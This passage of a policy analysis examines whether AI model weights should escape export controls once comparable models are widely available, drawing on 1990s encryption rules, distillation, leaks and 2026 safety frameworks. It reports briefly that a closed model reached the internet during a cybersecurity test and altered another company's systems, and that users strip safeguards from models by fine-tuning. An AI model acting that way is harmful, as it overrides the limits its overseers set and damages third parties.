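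The conditions in the Cryptography Note are more misleading, because a hosted model appears to meet them. Anyone with a credit card can buy a subscription, so the model seems to be on sale to the public without restriction. Users can't change its weights, and they don't need the supplier's help to install it because there is nothing to install. An open-weight model would probably fail, since its users can change it.

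This result comes from applying the availability test to the service and then exempting the weights. A bank's server software may encrypt payments for ten million customers, but that doesn't make it a mass-market product. If the bank wanted to export the software, BIS would ask how the software is sold, and the bank doesn't sell it. Likewise, the developer's service may have many users, but the developer doesn't sell the weights.

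Hosted access could also be mistaken for foreign availability. If a French company offers hosted access to a closed model as good as an American one, buyers elsewhere can get the model's answers but not its weights. The company or the French government could end this access, so the service would be poor evidence that an American control on weights had become pointless.

### What each user can do

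| | Customer of a hosted model | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| If the developer withdraws the model | Keeps old answers but gets no new ones | Keeps a working copy |
| Who can see the requests | The host | Nobody else, on the holder's own computers |
| Changing the model | Only what the host permits, such as a fine-tuning service | Any change to the weights, and no outside filters |
| Limits on use | The host's prices, quotas and account checks | The holder's computers and budget |
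| Passing it on | Can share answers or a password | Can send a full copy to anyone |

The clearest evidence on the first row is the June shutdown, when Anthropic turned off two models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose the ability to do this once they publish weights.

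The shutdown also revealed a weakness. Anthropic could cut off all its customers at once but couldn't cut off just the foreign ones. Export controls usually depend on who the recipient is, so a host that doesn't know who its customers are can comply only by closing the service. That harms every customer, as it did Legion, and a government may hesitate to require it for a model on which much of the economy depends.

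Monitoring is also incomplete. Reddie notes that many businesses build products on hosted models. The developer may see a request from such a business without knowing which of its customers made it. The developer can still demand that the business find out, and can close its account if it refuses, but it has no such relationship with someone who holds the weights.

Fine-tuning services reduce the difference shown in the third row, because customers have used them to weaken a model's safeguards. But the altered model normally stays on the host's servers, where the host can test or delete it.

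### Distillation

A customer can also use a hosted model to train another model that the host cannot delete. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model learns to imitate the first one's behavior without receiving its weights, and the developer keeps the second model's weights permanently.

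The best-known figures on the scale of copying come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could look like ordinary use. The total suggests a large effort to copy Claude, but it doesn't measure how much the copying improved anyone's model.

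In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them derived from R1's output. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47 percent.

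DeepSeek owned the model it was copying, so it could collect as much of R1's reasoning as it liked. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, came closer to what an outside customer can do. They fine-tuned an open-weight model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers collected from Google's hosted Gemini model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the same contest rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and to 56.7 percent when they made it reason for longer. Gemini scored 60 percent.

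These gains probably overstate what distillation can do in general. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so they more likely taught it to use what it already knew. Both experiments also included a test of difficult science questions, but neither measured skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons. Many hosts now hide a model's full reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training.

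Even on a cautious reading, a skilled developer can use distillation to copy some of a hosted model's ability and keep it, which weakens the claim that a host can withdraw everything it has provided. But distillation doesn't make the original weights available. If somebody distills a model and publishes the result, officials should compare the American weights with that published model, as they would with any other.

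### What hosted access can show

Wide hosted access is good evidence that people want and use a capability. It also gives officials a record of how people misuse the model, which they would not have for weights that a company had kept to itself. But an exemption for weights needs evidence that the capability can no longer be withdrawn, and hosted access is poor evidence of that.

The evidence of availability gets stronger as more copies leave the developer's control. A cloud company that hosts the model abroad holds a copy, but the developer can require it by contract to delete the file. A bank that runs the weights on its own computers is harder to check. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot recall them. An official should therefore give more importance to who holds a copy and who could make them give it up than to the number of subscribers.

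Recall matters little against an attacker who succeeds on the first try, in a single session. If a hosted model writes him a working attack on a power company's software, he can save the code. He doesn't need the weights, and shutting the model down the next day won't take the code away from him. Officials were worried about this kind of harm in June.

Most attackers would need more than one try, though, and a host can limit how many they get, whereas someone who holds the weights can remove the filters. If each harmful request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a host's filters, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). If the host closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The attacker can get back to 63 percent by opening 20 accounts, so the protection depends on how well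 the host checks who its customers are.

The host can also fix a weakness for all users once it learns of one. After a successful attack, it can search its records for other people who used the same method.

The objection supports stricter control of hosted models with dangerous skills, whether through export rules or some other law, but it gives little support to exempting their weights. If wide hosted access had been enough to exempt Fable 5, Anthropic could have sent the weights to customers abroad as soon as the service became popular, and those copies would have kept working on the evening of June 12.

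## How developers and governments respond to an availability test

If publishing a product lifts an export control, anyone who wants the control lifted has a reason to publish. Under entry 4E091, a release could also exempt other companies' closed models. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that BIS, when rescinding the rule, said it "has never been enforced", so nobody knows how developers would have responded. The best evidence comes from people who released encryption in the 1990s and from developers who have released open weights for other reasons.

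### PGP

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program he had written. A bill before the Senate included a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann says he was racing to release PGP before publishing such software became illegal. His lawyer wrote in a letter collected in *Dubois' correspondence* that Zimmermann meant the program for US citizens. Someone else put it on the internet, according to Reason's *Technology* (1994), and it soon reached London and Moscow.

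Zimmermann was therefore trying to prevent a domestic law, and he gained nothing under the export rules. Customs agents visited him in February 1993, and the government kept him under criminal investigation before closing the case without charges in January 1996. Zimmermann thought the investigation had made the program more popular. PGP had become the most widely used email encryption in the world, but exporting it still required a license.

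Zimmermann had more success with paper. The rules exempted printed code but not the same code on a disk, and the State Department had already let another author export a book containing encryption source code. In 1995, Zimmermann published PGP's source code as a book that people could scan back into a computer. PGP Inc. later did the same with version 5.0. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) describes how people legally exported copies of the version 5.0 book to Europe and scanned them there.

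### RC4

RC4 was one of the two ciphers that companies could export with 40-bit keys under the 1992 agreement. Its owner, RSA Data Security, kept the design secret. On September 9, 1994, someone posted code for it to the Cypherpunks mailing list through a service that removed the sender's name. Rochkind (1994), in *cypherpunks mentioned in Z Magazine*, reposted an article by Mark Chen, who wrote that simple tests had shown the code was genuine and that RSA did not know who had sent it.

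The poster's motive is unknown. RSA's president called the posting a theft of intellectual property and said that Customs and the FBI were investigating, according to *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* (King, 1994). He also said that systems using RC4 remained safe because an attacker who knew the design would still need the key. The leak may have helped RSA, since some customers had suspected a hidden way to read their messages and could now check for one. By December the dispute had died down, according to *DDJ article on RC4* (1994). In February 1996 RSA warned in *RC2 Source Code* (Baldwin, 1996) that someone had also disclosed source code for RC2, its other exportable cipher.

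The export limit stayed at 40 bits until the end of 1998 despite the leak, so an American company still needed a license to export a program that used RC4 with a longer key. But a foreign programmer could now write such a program without waiting for an American company to export one. The leak probably helped RSA's foreign competitors more than it helped American exporters.

### What the mass-market test offered a leaker

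Leaking a cipher did little to help a company qualify for mass-market treatment, because the company had to offer its own finished product to the public, and for years it also needed a government review. Leaking a program that a company sold only through private contracts would not change how the company sold it.

A leak could still help exporters argue that foreign buyers had alternatives, because foreign companies could build products from the leaked code. But from 1996 officials could ignore that argument for encryption. Publishing code brought a more direct benefit from January 2000, when people could post source code of any strength after notifying the government. Posting code still did not lift the export controls on proprietary products that other companies built with it.

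The equivalence clause let one company's product help another's qualify for looser export controls, after an official review. Entry 4E091 would have done the same for model weights without a review.

### Who would publish

A simple example shows which companies would have a reason to publish under such a rule. Suppose companies need a license to export closed weights that score higher than the best published model, which scores 70. Published weights are not controlled. Four American companies, A to D, have closed models.

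Each company compares two amounts. Its *licensing cost* is the profit it loses over the next year because it cannot freely send its weights abroad. Its *exclusivity* is the profit it would lose over the same year if anyone could run its model. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Company | Score | Licensing cost | Exclusivity | Net gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
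| A | 100 | 300 | 2,000 | −1,700 |
| B | 90 | 200 | 500 | −300 |
| C | 80 | 150 | 100 | +50 |
| D | 75 | 100 | 60 | +40 |

C and D would each gain by publishing, but D does better by waiting for C to publish. If C publishes, the limit rises to 80, so D no longer needs a license and saves $100 million without giving away its own model. C's free model may take some of D's customers, but D could not prevent that by publishing its weaker model.

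C can't rely on the others in the same way, because A and B would lose money by publishing and a release by D would raise the limit only to 75. C therefore publishes. More generally, the company that publishes is the most capable one whose licensing cost exceeds the value of its exclusivity. Less capable companies wait, and more capable ones remain subject to export controls.

The result changes if someone abroad is likely to publish soon. Suppose C expects a foreign open-weight model as good as its own in four months, about the average lag that Epoch AI found. If C waits, it saves $100 million in licensing costs over the last eight months of the year. If the foreign model also halves the value of C's exclusivity, C loses about $33 million over the same period. Waiting therefore leaves C about $67 million better off, compared with $50 million from publishing now. C should publish now only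 if it expects the foreign model to destroy more than three-quarters of the value of its exclusivity.

When foreign developers regularly release open models, American companies have less reason to publish their own models to escape a control, because they can wait for a foreign release to raise the limit.

### Four kinds of actor

A lagging company has the most reason to publish its model's weights, because fewer customers will pay for exclusive access to the model. The Chinese developer Z.ai seems to have been in this position when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Inc. Russia reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies doubted the model would soon bring in much revenue, because Z.ai lacked the computing power to serve large corporate customers reliably. A company loses less by letting others run its model if it can't serve those customers itself.

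Some companies also profit from free models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes "commoditizing a complement", or making one product cheap so that people buy more of another. A cloud company might give away a model to sell the computing power needed to run it. If B earned an extra $350 million this way, its loss of $300 million would become a gain of $50 million. B would then publish, the limit would rise to 90, and C and D would both wait.

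The leading company normally keeps its best model closed. In the example, escaping the control would cost A a net $1.7 billion. Waiting four months for an open model to catch up would cost it about $100 million in licensing for its current model, although by then it may have a newer model that needs a license. A could also publish last year's model to raise the limit and free a smaller closed model that it wanted to export. This would cost little, since the old model might bring in very little revenue.

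A foreign state-backed laboratory may not face American licensing costs, and its government may cover the income it loses by publishing its model weights. The laboratory might publish to win users abroad or to create demand for its country's chips. The United States may also have few penalties left to threaten it with. Z.ai, for example, was already on a US blacklist and used chips from the Chinese company Huawei for GLM-5.2, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026).

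Such a laboratory could also publish a model to loosen American controls. If it published a model that scored 100, all four American companies could export their weights freely. The foreign state could benefit even though it already has an equally good model, because two models with the same score can have different strengths. If A's model was much better at cyberattacks, and A stored the weights in data centers abroad that were easier to break into, the state could steal them more easily. This is hypothetical, and none of the foreign releases of 2026 shows signs of such a plan.

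An insider who leaks weights does not bear the company's losses. If an employee posts A's weights and the rule treats the leak as a publication, A could lose $2 billion in exclusivity, while the limit rises from 70 to 100. Among A's rivals, C and D would gain overall even if the free model eliminated their exclusivity, but B could lose more than it saved. A spy would more likely keep stolen weights secret, in which case the theft would not affect the limit.

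### Leaked and copied models

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. No US export control covered weights at the time, so the leaker was not trying to escape one. In July, Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2, under a license that allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have made that decision easier, but the order of events does not show that the leak caused it.

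Even after the leak, LLaMA would have failed the retail-sale condition of the mass-market test, because Meta chose who could have it and the leak did not change Meta's terms. It is less clear whether the leaked weights would have counted as "published" under the export rules. Anyone could download them, but Meta could argue that it had never lifted its restrictions on sharing them.

In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older model that the French developer had shared privately. Good security at Mistral's own offices would not have been enough to prevent the leak, because a developer that shares its weights with customers also has to trust their staff.

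A developer can also copy a closed model through distillation and publish the result. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, Stout recounts, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. If this is true and a rule like 4E091 had been in force, Moonshot could have freed other closed American models from control by copying Fable.

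### The June 2026 releases

Several developers promoted their models as alternatives to American ones after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) interprets three announcements as responses to American policy. On June 13, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. On June 14, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

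Their explanation accounts for the advertising better than for the models. Training a large model usually takes months, so an order issued on Friday evening can't explain why Z.ai had a model ready on Saturday. The order could at most have affected the launch date and the sales pitch. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, agrees that a Saturday launch was unusual and sees it as opportunistic marketing. But he connects it to a different complaint against Anthropic, about hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers.

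The June 13 launch also gave access only to Z.ai's paying subscribers. The company published the weights on June 16. Only the June 16 release would have mattered under a test based on published weights. Z.ai had already released popular open models before the American order.

The order probably increased demand. Chen and Soni (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic*, cite experts who thought that the order and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had driven customers toward GLM-5.2. The model was also attractive because it cost about a sixth as much to run as the leading closed American models. But the order, issued in June, can't explain most of the growth in the use of Chinese open models, which began much earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from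 under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026.

GLM-5.2 also gave David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, an argument against the American restrictions. He said in late June that the model was as good as the "currently available" models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that America could not risk slowing its companies down. Commerce lifted the restrictions within days, but Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the risk of diversion.

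Sacks's comparison would also have been weak evidence for lifting a control on Fable 5, because Fable 5 was not available when he spoke. He was comparing GLM-5.2 with less powerful models such as Claude Opus 4.8, and even then the result depended on the task. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26, according to Inc. Russia.

### How governments respond

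An availability test also gives a government that wants to keep control over closed models a reason to discourage publication, because each open release at a new level of capability makes that control harder to keep. American officials can restrict releases by American companies, but they have much less power over a laboratory in Beijing.

After the accusation against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting were possible for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Some officials also suggested export controls on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. Blacklisting a company restricts what Americans can send it but, as Stout points out, does not stop them from downloading its model.

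Controls on American open models would be easier to enforce but would have serious drawbacks. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. Another Just Security essay predicts that shutting down American open releases would push users toward Chinese models without slowing China's progress. If the rule counted foreign releases, the limit would keep rising even without American ones.

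In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argued that defenders need capable models to find and fix security flaws. That may be right, but Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sell chips or cloud computing, so they have a commercial reason to want more people running models.

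### Safeguards against gaming

A rule could count only lawful releases, so that leaking a model would not exempt anyone else's weights. Officials would then have to decide whether each release was lawful, which may be impossible when nobody knows who made it. In *RC4*, Gilmore (1994) thought that whoever posted the cipher had probably worked it out by taking apart programs on sale around the world, perhaps in a country that allowed this. If so, the posting might have been legal. The accusation against Moonshot could take years to settle, and people would be using Kimi K3 in the meantime.

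If the test ignored unlawful releases and A's weights leaked, anyone could download them, but A would still need a license to send a customer the same file. The rule would mostly burden the victim of the leak. A better version would exempt the leaked weights but not raise the limit for other models. It would be odd to still require licenses for B, C and D when a better model was free online, but doing so would keep A's rivals from benefiting under the rule from a leak.

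Another safeguard is a waiting period, so that a release raises the limit only after, say, six months. Officials would have time to check what the released model could do, and a company that published an old model to free a newer one would have to wait for the benefit. But the waiting period would not delay the release itself. If an open model caught up with A's after four months, A would need a license for ten months in total. Its licensing cost would rise from $100 million to $250 million, and for the last six months the control would cover a model no better than one anybody could download.

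A rule could also require an agency to find, before raising the limit, that a published model is comparable to the closed models the change would exempt. This would help against a form of gaming that the other safeguards miss. A company could train a weak model to do well on public benchmarks and publish it. The company would give away little of value, since the model would be poor at real work, but its high score could get better closed models exempted. Officials could catch this by using private tests.

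Such findings would be slow and open to lobbying. In the example, C and D would want the agency to approve a new model that scored 80, while A might want its competitors to still need licenses. Officials who wanted to keep a control could delay a finding or keep the evidence secret, as President Clinton did for encryption in 1996.

Finally, a rule could limit how fast the line rises, for example to 5 points every six months. If A's weights leaked, the line would move from 70 to 75 immediately, freeing only D. It would take 18 months to reach B's score of 90 and 30 months to reach A's. The limit has to apply per period rather than per release, because a company could get around a per-release limit by publishing several models. This safeguard reduces the damage from a leak or a mistaken test result, but it is also the bluntest. B would pay $300 million in licensing costs over those 18 months,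 even if officials knew from the first day that a better model was available to everyone.

The best combination is probably to exempt published weights immediately but require a finding before their publication exempts anyone else's weights. Requiring a license for the published file would achieve little, whereas a private transfer of different weights could still give the recipient something new. This combination would reduce the incentive to publish one model in order to exempt other, closed models. A company like C could still publish its own model to exempt it, and a company like Z.ai could still publish to win customers.

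## What an availability test gives up compared with a capability test

An availability test for model weights can exempt a dangerous model because people can already get it, and control a harmless one because they can't. A capability test avoids both problems because it classifies models by what they can do.

### The concessions

Under an availability test, an item's danger would no longer decide its treatment. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked. Officials applying a capability test would have to find out, but under an availability test, whether they worked could not change the model's classification.

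Under an availability test, the least cautious developer that can build a given model could also exempt everyone else's comparable models by publishing its own. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that nobody should publish, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A capability test couldn't recall the published weights either, but the release would not exempt the other nine developers' models.

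Models can move from controlled to exempt but not back, because people keep their copies of published weights. MacCarthy disputes part of this, arguing that most people get open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, and that a US ban could reach both. Such a ban would probably keep ordinary businesses from using a model, but it would do much less to stop an attacker who already had the weights and a computer that could run them.

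Finally, an availability test leaves the first release of a new capability to some other rule, because there is nothing to compare the model with until it is released, when it is too late to stop it. The US government's voluntary pre-release review of advanced models could have been that rule, but on August 4, 2026, the White House told AI companies that the review would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that this was the position "at least for now."

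MacCarthy finds it odd that Meta's plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would alone take that model outside the review, even though the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. By contrast, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to test its closed model Astra before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

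### What the government gets in return

An availability test spares domestic companies a burden that achieves little when foreign buyers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Stout adds that controls can strengthen foreign suppliers. He cites a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China. The study found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Those were physical goods, which are easier to stop at a border than files, so controls on published weights would probably work less well.

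Open models also let defenders use the technology more widely. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas open models could cheaply detect phishing or review security logs on the devices. A vice president of the French developer Mistral told CNN that companies in regulated industries use open models to build their own cybersecurity defenses. Mistral has an interest in saying this because it sells products based on open models, but the claim is plausible anyway, since a bank that can't send its data to an outside host has few other options.

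Companies can also predict the result of an availability test more easily, at least for their own published files. The result is harder to predict when an exemption depends on a comparison with another company's model, as in 4E091. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came as an unpublished letter, days after the models' release. At a summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

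Officials can put the effort they save into places where controls work. Stout would focus on companies that host models, which can see payments, new accounts and suspicious patterns of questions. Khawam also thinks export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Whether encryption was mainly protective

The government could perhaps accept these drawbacks for encryption because encryption mostly protects people. A shop that encrypts its customers' card numbers harms nobody, and the customers are safer if every other shop does the same. The National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the advantages of using cryptography more widely outweighed the disadvantages.

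Police and intelligence agencies had a serious opposing argument. A court can authorize a wiretap on a kidnapper, but the order is useless if investigators can't read what they intercept. The people harmed are the kidnapper's victims, who had no say in his choice of software. Officials also can't easily count the cases they lose this way, because investigators may not seek a wiretap they expect to fail.

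Encryption seems to have hindered wiretapping only a little in the first decade after decontrol, and less than the police had feared. US courts began collecting figures on encryption in wiretaps in 2001, and their annual reports listed no case in which it had kept investigators from getting the plain text until the report for 2012, which listed four. These figures leave out intelligence work and locked phones, and strong encryption became much more common in messaging apps afterward, so they don't settle the later dispute over police access.

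BIS has kept codebreaking and network-intrusion tools out of the mass-market exemption however widely companies sell them. Availability was therefore not a sufficient reason for decontrol, and the exclusion suggests that encryption's protective role also mattered.

The government relaxed its encryption controls when they became too hard to maintain, and encryption's protective uses then made the change easier to accept. Those uses can't explain the timing, because encryption protected bank transfers in 1992 just as it did in 2000.

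The same AI model can be used to protect or to harm. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Those findings could help a maintainer repair the software or a criminal break into computers.

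If everyone got access on the same day to a model that finds software flaws, attackers would have an advantage. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair and install it on millions of machines, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Giving defenders the model some months earlier could reverse that advantage. The case for availability is weaker in biology, because a model that helps design a pathogen doesn't give its other users immunity. Wide distribution of a cipher makes most of its users safer, but the effect of distributing a model widely depends on what the model can do and who gets it first.

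### Rules that keep a capability test

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives open models a limited exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source license does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

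The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in 4E091. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are public.

Under the EU AI Act, wide use can count against a model. When the European Commission decides whether a smaller model poses systemic risk, it can consider how many people use the model. It presumes a large effect on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access. This makes sense for a rule about harm, since a flaw in a popular model affects more people. But the Act is not an export control, and although a European regulator can fine a developer for a dangerous open release, it cannot recall the release.

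The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, took a middle position in a July 2024 report that BIS later cited when it exempted published weights. It advised the government not to restrict open weights immediately, but to monitor their *marginal risk* and be ready to act if the evidence of risk grew strong enough. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Under this approach, evidence from a released model can justify restricting the next one, but it comes too late to restrict the released model.

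### When a rival has released it first

Some developers use similar reasoning in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. OpenAI also promises to stay "more protective than the other AI developer." Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

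The last promise would require little of a developer if the other model had open weights, because users can remove that model's safeguards and almost any safeguard on a hosted model would be more protective. Most of the constraint would have to come from the condition about overall risk. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than those of the least careful developer.

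OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. On September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

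Safeguards take enough computing power to make such a clause tempting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. On November 30, OpenAI admitted in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept comparable standards. This lack of information would make it hard to confirm the facts about a closed rival, though anyone can test an open-weight model.

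Anthropic's policy changed more in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a policy that takes other developers into account. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company argue that its models add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other systems.

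Anthropic has a separate commitment for when it is clearly ahead. If it had a model that could, for example, replace its entire research staff, and no competitor was close, it would delay the model until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, so other developers' conduct can raise its standard as well as lower it. These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

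### Small risks that add up

Suppose a government permits any open release that scores within 5 points of the best published model on a test of dangerous skills. If the best model scores 70, six releases could raise the top score to 100 without any of them adding more than 5 points. Officials would then have approved a 30-point increase that they might have refused from a single release.

This is a good objection to comparing each model only with the previous one, but it is weaker when the new models duplicate the old. Twenty open models with the same abilities don't give an attacker twenty times as much help, though more copies and more choice may make those abilities a little easier to use.

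Officials could avoid the problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It considers whether a model can replace experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, for example if the team had only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, a new model can't look harmless by comparison with others released since then.

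Measuring from a fixed starting point still doesn't show that controlling the seventh model would help. If the sixth is already public and the seventh adds nothing, controlling the seventh leaves the public with the same 30-point increase. The government therefore has to decide before the releases begin how large a total increase it will accept.

### Positions in the 2026 debate

The dispute in Washington over open weights had more than two sides. The White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Yet the administration left open models out of its safety review. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

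The companies' July letter against banning open weights had 25 signatories at first, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. It later had more than 230 besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to an essay in Lawfare. The signatories also argued that a ban would drive innovation overseas. Chinese models already accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*.

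OpenAI later signed the letter, but the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which were putting pressure on their prices.

Some arguments against open weights are economic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that free models discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies that Linux copied many functions of Windows and became the foundation of much of cloud computing, while companies earned their money from other products. Even if Ball is right, lost investment is not evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

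Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. MacCarthy agrees that the same review should cover both and opposes a general ban on open models. He would ban only those that fail the review, and would require models to pass it before they can enter the US market, partly to give China a reason to cooperate. An undated essay in Just Security also supports judging open models one at a time.

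The argument that controls are futile is strongest against bans on weights that are already public and against attempts to stop foreign releases. It doesn't justify excluding an unreleased American model from review, because nobody outside the company has the weights yet. A review could still slow American developers and send some users to foreign models, but a delay of a few weeks would have much smaller effects than a ban. MacCarthy and Amodei have the better argument on this point.

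### A hybrid rule

A government could combine the two tests. It would set a capability ceiling for each dangerous skill, and a model above any ceiling would need a license even if similar models were widely available. The availability test would apply to models below every ceiling. Under that test, published weights would be exempt immediately, and closed weights would be exempt once officials found a published model that matched them in each dangerous skill. Before a developer published a model more capable than any already reviewed, officials would test the most dangerous version that users could realistically make from it.

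The Cryptography Note had part of this structure while its 64-bit limit lasted. OpenAI's framework also shows how the review could work. It counts a decision to release weights as a change that can require a new assessment, calls for testing fine-tuned versions if the weights will be public, and treats the results as a lower bound on what users could achieve.

Suppose an American company wants to publish a model. After testers remove its refusals and fine-tune it, it scores 55 in biology and 78 in cyberattack. The best published model scores 50 and 60, and the ceiling for each skill is 70. Four months later, which is about how long open models have recently taken to catch up, a foreign developer publishes a model that scores 50 and 80.

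| Rule | When the company finishes its model | After the foreign release |
|---|---|---|
| Availability test that exempts published weights | Can publish | Can publish |
| Capability test | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| Hybrid with a fixed ceiling | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| Hybrid with an exception for matched skills | Needs a license | Can publish after an official finding |

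Unlike the availability test, both versions of the hybrid let officials examine the model before the foreign release, while only the company has it, and refuse to let its weights be the first released at that level of cyber skill. The company can still offer hosted access to vetted defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, and software makers have four months to fix the flaws the model finds.

After the foreign release, a fixed ceiling would block an American model that is less dangerous in cyberattack than one anybody can download. A ceiling that rose automatically would again let the least cautious foreign developer set the level. The exception is a compromise that would let the company publish once officials had confirmed that the foreign model was at least as good at cyberattack as its own. The company's model wouldn't need a match in biology because its biology score is below the ceiling.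 A later model that scored 85 in cyberattack or 72 in biology would still need a license.

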